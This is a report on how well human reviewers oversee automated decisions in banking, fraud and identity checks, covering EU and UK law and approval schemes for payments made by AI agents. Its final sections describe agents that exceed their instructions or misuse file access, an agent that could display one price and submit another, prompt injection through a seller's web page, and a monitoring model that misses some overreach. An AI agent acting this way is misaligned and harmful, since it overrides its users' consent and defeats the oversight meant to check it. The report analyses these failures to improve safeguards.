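In most laboratory tests, half the pairs of faces are mismatches, whereas a bank may see one impostor in a hundred applicants or fewer. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Someone who has just seen 30 genuine customers in a row needs stronger evidence to believe the next is an impostor. If 100 of a service's 10,000 applicants were impostors, reviewers would let through 25 at the lower miss rate and nearly 50 at the higher one.

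Kokje and colleagues tested whether mismatches are harder to spot when they are rare, using 78 people who received advice from FaceNet, and found no significant effect. Each person saw blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches. But the 5% block contained only two mismatches, one of which came with wrong advice, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. In the 10% block, the extra difficulty with mismatches came very close to statistical significance. Participants also became more inclined to answer "match" in the 10% and 5% blocks, as they had in earlier studies.

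The danger therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain. *You shall not pass* found that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even when that kind made up 20% of the pairs. It argues that laboratory tests probably understate the problem because fake IDs are much rarer than that outside the laboratory.

Sending reviewers only suspicious cases helps them catch fraud, because fraud is more common among those cases. At the online retailer in the next two experiments, about 15% of the purchases in the review band were fraudulent. Fraud is less common among the cases seen by a reviewer who checks every new customer's selfie.

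### Fraud analysts and model scores

Two experiments with Feedzai staff tested professional fraud analysts, unlike the simulations behind DeCCaF. Both used the same three analysts, the same retailer and the same kind of model, a random forest in use in late 2019. The analysts saw only purchases for which the model's prediction was uncertain.

In both experiments, the analysts first worked from the purchase details alone, then also saw the model's score, and finally saw the score with an explanation listing the six facts that had affected it most. Half the purchases were fraudulent in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used the true fraud rate of 15% and also let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague.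 The ranges below cover three methods of explanation.

| Study | Analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases refused | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Purchase details | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| 2021 | Details and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| 2021 | Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 |
| 2022 | Purchase details | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 |
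| 2022 | Details and score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 |
| 2022 | Details, score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 |

The two studies found different effects of the score on accuracy. In the 2021 study, the score made analysts faster, but their accuracy was barely better than chance. In the 2022 study, it made them faster and more accurate, because they refused fewer honest customers. The later result deserves more weight because that study used a realistic fraud rate and 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300. An analyst who expects fraud to be uncommon will approve too many purchases if half of them are fraudulent.

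Accuracy is a poor guide here, though. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything without looking would be 85% accurate, which is better than any result in the 2022 study. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead measured the revenue lost to mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase and a wrongful refusal 0.8 times. The analysts lost 9.5% with the details alone and 8.9% with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If frauds and honest purchases were of similar value, approving everything would have lost about 13%, more than the analysts lost in either case.

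The analysts themselves worked only slightly faster with the score. Most of the time saving, about 22 of the 28 seconds per case, came from sending fewer cases to senior analysts. The researchers added ten minutes for each case sent to a senior analyst, and the score cut the share of such cases from 5.9% to 2.2%.

Explanations didn't help in the 2022 study. They slowed the analysts down, and the share of frauds caught fell by about ten percentage points, though with only about 75 frauds in each condition, that fall was not statistically significant. Explanations made of randomly chosen facts worked about as well as real ones, but the analysts felt less sure with them. The analysts were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of up to 36% with an explanation.

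This is a reason to distrust studies that ask reviewers what they think of a tool. *Enhancing Trust and Safety in Digital Payments* (2024) had experienced scam reviewers rate a language model's verdicts and reasons, and reports that 93.33% of the verdicts were right. The evaluation covered 40 transactions, but no whole number out of 40 gives that percentage, so it presumably comes from a smaller group. Modern language models may well write much better explanations than a list of six facts, but reviewers' ratings don't measure whether those explanations help them catch more fraud.

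The invented reviewer used earlier to set the review band looks too accurate. His value for 1 − m − f was 0.65, whereas the real analysts' best was 0.49 − 0.12, or 0.37. At that level, reviewing the £2,000 payment would be worth less than £15 instead of almost £26. Reviewers who can ring the customer should do better, since these analysts had only the information on the screen.

Neither experiment compared the analysts with the model deciding alone on the same purchases. The experiments show how information changes an analyst's decisions, but not whether the retailer needed the analysts.

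### Loan officers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment to test whether people correct a biased model. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

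According to a European Commission summary of the project, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair AI, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

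The Commission has described these results in two different ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. Both can be true if people seldom followed either kind, but they suggest different remedies. A bank whose reviewers copy a biased model should fix the model, but a fairer model will only partly solve the problem if reviewers ignore it and apply their own biases.

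Human judgement looks better in field experiments on profit, at least in some kinds of lending. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores and gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to adjust the score using their own judgement. Sutherland (2021) reports in *Technology is changing lending* that when lenders departed from the model's recommendation, larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders followed.

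*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, describes an experiment at one of the ten largest American car lenders, with 2 million loan applications across 40 states. Loans approved by the machine did better in several respects than those approved by people, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*.

These findings are compatible if people help mainly when they know something the model doesn't. A supplier deciding how much credit to give a regular customer may know that the customer has just won a big contract, whereas a car-loan underwriter works mostly from the same form as the model. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, directly supports this. Loan officers there added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which doesn't fit into a form,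 and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

A loan officer who adjusts credit limits profitably could still treat women worse than men, and the slider results don't rule that out.

### Three people and one wrong payment

Banks often guard against mistakes by requiring a second or third person to approve a large payment. Citibank did this in August 2020 and still sent almost $900 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It had meant to pay them about $7.8 million in interest. People approved what a computer system showed them, much as reviewers of AI decisions do, though no AI made the decision in this case.

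According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling on the dispute, one contractor entered the payment, another checked it, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. To pay the interest, they had to process the loan in the software as if Revlon were repaying all of it, while diverting the principal to an internal account. This required changing three fields on the screen, but they changed only the one labelled "principal", and all three believed this was enough.

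The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. Everyone already expected some interest to go out, so the warning gave them no new information. If the screen had shown the total next to the expected $7.8 million, someone would probably have stopped the payment.

Three checks gave little more protection than one because the checkers shared a mistaken belief. Each later checker may also have looked less closely because someone else had already looked. One case can't show how often second approval fails, and successful checks rarely reach a court. But this case shows that an approver needs to check the outcome, here the amount leaving the bank, not just whether a colleague filled in the form as expected.

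Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, and an appeal court reversed his decision in September 2022. Undoing one wrong payment took two years of litigation, even between large, identifiable institutions.

### Deciding before seeing the score

One remedy is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the model's. This stops them from copying the model's score and lets the bank measure how accurate they are without it. The best argument for doing this is that averaging separate judgements has worked well.

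The bank has to hide the score until the reviewer has committed to a decision, because telling reviewers to disregard it is not enough. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which software influenced people's answers even when they were told to ignore it.

But a reviewer can make a good first judgement and still reach the wrong final decision. Mueller and colleagues' participants always decided first, yet they still overruled software that was never wrong. It may be better to combine the reviewer's judgement with the software's output by a fixed rule, or to send disagreements to somebody else, than to let the reviewer choose between them. Disagreement would be a good reason to extend the hold on an irreversible payment.

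Hiding the score also slows reviews. In the 2022 fraud experiment, a case took 79 seconds without the score and 51 with it, including the senior analysts' time. A busy team could hide the score on a random tenth of cases, which would be enough to measure its effect.

A milder approach is to encourage reviewers to disagree with the AI. In a field experiment, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were prompted to question an AI's recommendations, as the experiment's author, Tian Lu, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The prompt seems most useful when officers have information of their own. If they don't, encouraging disagreement could produce more suspicious reviewers like the one in the first table.

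### A second, independent reviewer

If two passport officers each miss 14% of impostors, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 2%. But if either officer can reject an applicant, the share of genuine people wrongly rejected rises from 6% to nearly 12%.

The calculation fails if the same lookalikes fool everyone, or if the second officer can see what the first one decided. At Citibank, the errors were almost completely correlated. A second reviewer should therefore start from the original evidence, and ideally have different information or a different way of working. For faces, Phillips and colleagues' result suggests that a good algorithm gives a better second opinion than another examiner.

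Reviewing each case twice also halves the number of cases a team can decide, so a bank would have to reserve double review for decisions such as the £45,000 transfer, where an error would be large and hard to undo.

### Planted test cases

A bank can plant cases with known answers in the review queue, such as forged licences made by its own staff. Because it knows the truth about every planted case, it can measure how often reviewers are wrong, which it can't do from ordinary work. If a team misses 20 of 100 planted fakes, its true miss rate for fakes of that kind is probably between 13% and 29%.

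Planted cases are a good way to measure how alert reviewers are. They might also keep reviewers alert by making fraud less rare, but a bank would probably have to add too many for this to be practical. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are impostors. The bank would have to add 100 fakes to raise the share to 10%, the level at which people in the earlier experiment still missed nearly half. To reach 50%, it would have to add 980, which would almost double the reviewers' work.

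Planted fakes can also give reviewers the feedback that passport officers lack. White and colleagues describe training with feedback as promising, though the improvements so far are modest. The fakes have to be realistic, because if reviewers learn to recognise them, the bank will only measure how well its staff spot tests.

### Rotation and selection

According to the review *Understanding face matching*, people miss more mismatches as a session goes on, when they are under time pressure, and when they are short of sleep. Their accuracy on genuine matches stays much the same over a long session, so a manager who hears only from wrongly rejected customers would not notice the decline.

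*Face matching in a long task* tested enforced rests and switching desks, and neither maintained accuracy. Switching to a different kind of work, such as from checking selfies to reviewing payment alerts, might work better, but a bank would have to test it.

Choosing the right people looks more promising. Some of the passport officers made no mistakes on a test, while others scored below 70%, when guessing would have given them 50%. White and colleagues note that these differences are stable when people repeat the same test, so a bank could test applicants before giving them this work. It should score false matches and false rejections separately, because a recruit who leans towards "same person" would rarely reject honest customers but would let in more impostors than her overall score suggests.

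## What the law requires of human review

Laws on automated decisions mostly regulate whether a person takes part, and rarely how often that person is right. Suppose a lender's model refuses a woman's loan application. A law might require a person to decide her case before the refusal takes effect. It might allow the automatic refusal but give her the right to have a person review it. Or it might require somebody to supervise the model across all applicants, who need not read her application. These duties are separate, so a lender can meet any one of them and still fail the other two.

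### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns the first two duties. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing".
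3. It has legal effects for that person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so the customer doesn't have to invoke it. An institution may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions has to provide the same rights. According to the GDPR's preamble, such a law could cover the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.

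A lender can therefore have a person decide first, or rely on an exception and offer human review afterwards. The second option is usually far cheaper. In an invented example, a lender refuses 30,000 applications a year. If each takes 20 minutes to review, deciding them all by hand takes 10,000 hours. If 2% of those applicants contest the refusal and each challenge takes an hour, the lender needs only 600 hours. But the contract exception requires automation to be necessary, which is presumably easier to show for a payment that must be processed within ten seconds than for a loan that could wait until the next day.

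Identity checks face a stricter rule because the GDPR includes biometric data used to identify somebody in its special categories, along with data on health and ethnicity. An institution can base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A bank that automatically turns away applicants whose selfies fail the face match may therefore need their explicit consent or such a law, even if it could automatically refuse a loan under the contract exception.

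### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

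The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It wanted to close a gap that would have left OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would have owed her none because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates a score.

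The Court did not say how strongly a bank must draw on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. A court might rule differently on an agency whose low scores led to refusal 60% of the time.

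Adding a reviewer at the bank may not change the agency's legal position. The Court considered the "solely automated" condition met because SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and did not examine what bank staff did with the result. If a loan officer reads every file carefully but refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score could still count as a decision by the agency.

### The reviewer who nearly always agrees

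When a bank uses its own model, a human reviewer's involvement may take the decision out of Article 22. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that this involvement must be more than "a token review". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) similarly advised in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. In the ICO's view, as described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases.

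Both parts of that test matter, because a high rate of agreement with the model proves little. Of the three invented reviewers compared earlier, the careful one agreed with the model 97% of the time and still improved on its results. The suspicious one agreed only 91% of the time and made the results worse, though he would look the most independent to a regulator.

The reviewer's actions before agreeing would be better evidence. Spending eight seconds on a case without opening the applicant's documents is hard to call an assessment. If he records his own decision before he sees the score, the bank can show that he reached it independently, even if his decisions nearly always match the score.

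### Later rulings, a large fine and pending amendments

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on the trade secrecy that SCHUFA had relied on. Rijo explains that institutions must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information. An applicant who knows which facts counted against her has a much better chance of showing a human reviewer that one of them is wrong.

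The largest penalty so far concerns how a taxi app, not a bank, handled suspected fraud. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and permanently deactivated others for persistently low ratings. Uber has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in these decisions, Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*.

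If the fine is upheld on appeal, banks should take notice, because even a temporary account freeze can harm a customer just as much.

The GDPR may change. EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amendments on 21 October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that talks could start only after the European Parliament had agreed its own. The member states' text includes a derogation for processing sensitive data in biometric verification, with added safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The derogation could make automated face matching easier to justify. Rijo also says the European Commission has tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The Court's reading stands until an amendment becomes law.

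### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has already loosened its limits on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026. The ICO describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A British lender can now generally refuse a loan automatically if it tells the applicant about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for special category data.

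The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), expects the person involved to:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
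- take account of the relevant data and factors behind it

The ICO wants human involvement in every case before the decision applies to the customer, along with a record of what the person did. Several common arrangements would not meet this standard. A bank that spot-checks a random 10% of cases has automated the other 90%. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, and it seems that choosing its thresholds wouldn't either. A refusal that is reviewed only after it takes effect is still automated, although the review may satisfy the customer's right to human intervention.

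A similar problem arises when a payment waits in the queue until its hold expires and the system refuses it by default. The bank may have intended a human review, but no person decided the case, so the refusal was automated. If it significantly affects the customer, she should have the right to challenge it.

Whether a decision is significant depends on the customer's circumstances. The ICO says that freezing a bank account over possible fraud can be significant. Refusing a payment for a £45,000 house deposit probably is too, but refusing one for a £60 pair of shoes probably isn't. If an institution can't confidently tell which people a decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone. A bank rarely knows what a payment is for, so it may have to apply them to most large payments. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that the same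 rights can apply to some purchases by AI agents.

HMRC's child benefit suspensions came before the new rules and involved no AI model, but under the ICO's criteria the staff who made them would have struggled to show that they had considered the relevant facts.

None of these criteria requires reviewers to be accurate. The passport officers who accepted 14% of impostors had authority, training and long experience, and might well have met the criteria.

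The ICO's guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that accompanies the draft acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

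Rijo reports that California's privacy regulator finalised new rules in July 2025, that another state office approved them on 23 September 2025, and that their duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

### Supervision under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with supervising a system as a whole. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Another article requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

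This doesn't create a right to have a person decide each case. A lender could probably comply by having trained staff monitor the model's refusal rates, investigate odd results and switch the model off when something goes wrong, even if most applicants never deal with a person.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

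These duties cover few of the decisions made by banks and identity services because of how the Act defines high-risk uses. The definition includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. It also excludes biometric verification whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

| Automated decision | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
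|---|---|---|
| Refusing a consumer loan because of a credit score | Applies | Will apply |
| Freezing an account on suspicion of fraud | Applies if the effect is significant | Doesn't apply |
| Rejecting a new customer whose selfie doesn't match her licence | Applies if the effect is significant, with stricter limits on biometric data | Doesn't apply |

Searching for the same face on other accounts is harder to classify. It compares one face with many, so the exclusion for verification doesn't obviously cover it. But an applicant who takes a selfie is actively involved, which suggests that the search isn't remote identification, so the two-person rule wouldn't apply.

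The EU has postponed the start of duties for listed high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products will now start on 2 August 2028.

The exclusions seem poorly matched to the harm. A loan applicant can often try another lender, while someone whose account is frozen may have no way to buy food that night. Legislators had a reason to exempt fraud detection, since extra duties could slow a service that protects customers. But the exemption means the EU's most detailed rules on supervising AI don't cover account freezes, which leaves Article 22 as the main legal basis for human review of them.

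### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because people are mostly unable to supervise algorithms as the rules expect. He says the rules legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can present the human reviewer as a safeguard without fixing the system. They also let the agency and its supplier shift the blame for mistakes onto the reviewer. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

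The experiments on faces and fraud largely support his first claim, although loan officers who had their own information sometimes improved on the model. His claim about legitimising flawed systems is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether an institution would have dropped a bad model if the law had not let it add a reviewer.

Under Article 22, a lender whose automated refusals break the law can bring them outside the prohibition by adding a person who meaningfully reviews each one, without improving the model. The UK's safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so if the lender's reviewer counts as meaningfully involved, the customer loses her right under them to a human review afterwards. A fairly weak review before the decision could therefore deprive her of a better one later, although she could still complain to the lender and the ombudsman.

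One reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. It gives the affected person a hearing and someone to hold responsible. A family that cancelled a trip to Portugal because of illness can explain this to a person, and may reasonably feel wronged if a machine stops their benefit and no one will listen. That would be true even if reviewers were no more accurate than the software.

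This reply is much stronger for reconsideration after a decision than for review before it. A reviewer who only checks a score gives the applicant no hearing, and she may not know that he exists. When she contests the decision, she can provide facts that the model didn't have. This also makes the reviewer more likely to correct a mistake, as happened when some child benefit claimants sent HMRC more evidence.

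It is less convincing about responsibility. A reviewer who has six minutes per case, no say over the threshold and a manager who counts his decisions is the wrong person to blame for a flawed model. Customers would be better served if the bank named the executive who approved the model and its thresholds, and held that executive accountable for how many errors the reviewers miss.

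## Approving payments that an AI agent proposes

A customer can now ask an AI agent to choose, order and pay for something. Freshfields gives the example of a customer who asks for a holiday in Argentina below a set price, which the agent books with whichever of her cards earns the most rewards. The customer's role becomes approving payments, either by consenting to one the agent has chosen or by setting limits and letting the agent pay within them.

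When an agent proposes a payment, the customer's bank can still score it, hold it and pass it to a reviewer, but the evidence for judging it changes. Many fraud systems raise an alert when several payment requests arrive in quick succession, because that often means a thief has taken over the account. An agent acting for the real customer can produce the same pattern in seconds. Freshfields suggests giving the fraud model the customer's original instruction and the agent's identity and payment history. A reviewer's phone call to the customer may also be less useful. A customer who typed in a payee's name can say why she is paying him, but if she told an agent to arrange a holiday, she may not recognise the hotel's name.

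### From proposal to payment

Google's AP2 is a specification for purchases like these. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who has to check what, while AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, covers the pause for approval. Suppose the couple now have their house and ask an agent to buy a washing machine. Combining the two documents gives this sequence:

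1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a digitally signed order for one machine at £420. The agent pauses.
2. The system saves the state of the task, including the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the data it used, so that it can resume the same task an hour later.
3. A separate screen shows the approver the payee, the amount and what she is buying.
4. She consents, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs the approval.
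5. The company that holds her card details checks the approval and issues a payment token for this order.
6. The shop compares the approval with the current basket and takes the payment. The shop and its payment processor then return signed receipts.

AP2 calls the approval screen a Trusted Surface. It must run on deterministic code, without a language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. An agent that drew its own screen could show £420 but submit a payment of £4,200. The approval also contains a hash of the shop's order, which is a short code computed from the order's contents. Changing the price or the product model changes the hash, and the shop must then reject the approval.

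The customer may still have to trust the agent's provider, because in one arrangement in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the provider runs the approval screen and signs with its own key.

These checks would not have saved the house deposit. If an agent had read the forged email and proposed the £45,000 transfer, the screen would have shown the amount and purpose the couple expected. Once they approved it, exactly that payment would have gone to the criminal. A better screen would also show that the account details came by email that morning and differ from those in an older letter. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when people see only the proposed action, without its data sources or possible consequences.

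If the approver doesn't respond in time, AWS recommends asking somebody else or using a safe default, typically refusing the payment. But if the payment is for a train ticket whose price goes up at midnight, a refusal could make the approver miss the lower fare.

### Permission in advance

Asking a customer to approve a small purchase may cost more than it saves. In an invented example, 2% of an agent's purchases are mistakes, half the money spent on them can't be recovered, and the customer catches half the mistakes if asked. Checking a purchase of value V saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × V, or 0.005V. If she values her time at £15 an hour, a 20-second check costs about 8p, so it is worthwhile only for purchases above about £17. Checking a £420 washing machine saves £2.10 on average, which would justify about eight minutes of her time.

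For smaller purchases, she could sign a permission once and let the agent act within it. AP2 calls this the "human not present" mode. She approves a set of constraints on the trusted screen, and the signed permission names the agent's cryptographic key so that no other agent can use it. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the purchase itself. The shop checks the order against her constraints, and the company holding her card details checks the payment against them. Either can return an error that brings her back to approve the purchase herself.

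Limits on amount, payee and time protect her in different ways:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | One very large loss | Many small losses, unless she also caps the total |
| Payee | Payments to unknown sellers | The wrong goods from the right shop |
| Time | Misuse of an old permission | Any mistake before the permission expires |

If a customer lets an agent spend up to £60 a week at one supermarket for four weeks, she can lose at most £240, and the supermarket would probably refund some of that. Freshfields describes another cap, a prepaid "AI wallet" that the agent can spend from without asking. Both need a way to enforce the total.

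AP2 forbids an agent from using a permission for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection for the first. The specification makes the agent responsible for following this rule, but also treats the agent as a potential attacker. A card issuer would therefore be wise to keep its own record of which permissions an agent has already used.

AWS says that a standing permission should cover only a specific command, a specific resource or a narrow range of inputs, and that the customer should be able to revoke it. Riskier operations should need fresh confirmation or be ineligible for standing permission. AWS warns against letting a language model make the final decision about which actions need approval if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent. Otherwise, a dishonest seller could put text on a web page that causes the model to classify a payment as low-risk.

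Some evidence counts against relying on rules that users write in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote policies in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods.

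However, participants who could set standing rules chose "ask" for most of them, so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a fixed £60 limit at one shop, which software can enforce without asking anyone. But it suggests that customers will still need good approval screens even if they have a settings page.

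### Where the payment schemes require a person

AP2 requires the customer to consent either to the finished order or, in advance, to the constraints on it. Its documentation also describes a signal showing the card network and issuing bank that an agent is involved and whether the user is present, which could help the bank decide whether to review the payment.

When a customer asks an AI agent to buy something, Visa authenticates the instruction with a passkey, a login credential stored on the customer's device. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, the customer can set spending limits and permitted merchant types in advance, or ask to be prompted for approval in real time.

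Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, introduced with Google, links a customer's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record. The customer must complete a biometric step before the agent can buy anything, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets passkey standards. When a person is in the loop, the record shows that the customer approved the basket. For more autonomous purchases, Mastercard leaves merchants to assess whether they need further confirmation.

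| Scheme | When a person must act | Who can ask for more confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | When approving the order, or constraints in advance | The merchant or the company holding the card details |
| Visa | When instructing the agent | The customer can choose real-time prompts |
| Mastercard | At the payment, or when authorising it in advance | The merchant |

So a person takes part in every purchase under these schemes, but she may do so days before the agent picks a seller. Merchants have mixed incentives to check with her again, because another prompt may prevent a dispute but may also lose the sale.

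British and European law usually requires payment firms to authenticate a customer with two independent factors, such as a PIN and a fingerprint, when she starts an electronic payment. An AI agent can't provide a fingerprint and shouldn't have the PIN. Freshfields suggests using a token, limited in time and scope, to show that the customer authenticated herself earlier. But the rules don't explicitly cover authentication by software, so firms may need guidance from regulators.

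### How often agents act and people approve

The best recent data come more from software work than from payments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that use Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Software engineering accounted for almost half the calls, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

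The 0.8% figure counts individual actions, and one task may involve many. If a task took 100 actions and each independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 55%. This is only an illustration, because real actions aren't independent. The figures also don't show whether a person approved the irreversible actions. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't see every safeguard its customers used.

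Anthropic found that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This works in programming when earlier code can be restored, but interrupting an agent after it has made an instant payment is too late to stop the transfer.

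Users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An attentive user would also accept most requests if most were sensible, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know what share of the accepted requests were harmful, and whether that share rises with the number of prompts.

Anthropic's alternative is to have a model approve the actions. In tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. A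 payment system avoids this error if each approval covers one order or a precise set of limits.

### Approval fatigue in software work

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) report in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products ask people to approve actions as they arise. One programming task can produce dozens of requests. Sending more actions for approval offers more protection in principle but makes a product more tiring to use.

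Two studies, both of software work rather than payments, show how that protection can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of programming agents misusing access to files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often by turning prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems. In most of the 105 reports, therefore, nobody was reviewing individual actions.

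These reports cover only things that went wrong or could have, so they don't show how often approval fails. Many involved several causes. The researchers counted 168 reports with mistakes by the model and 218 with failures in the software that runs the agent and limits its actions.

An uninformative prompt typically shows a command without its effects. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file could contain almost anything. In the same way, a payment screen might ask the customer to approve "checkout" without showing the total. Citibank's staff saw a similar warning before they sent almost $900 million by mistake.

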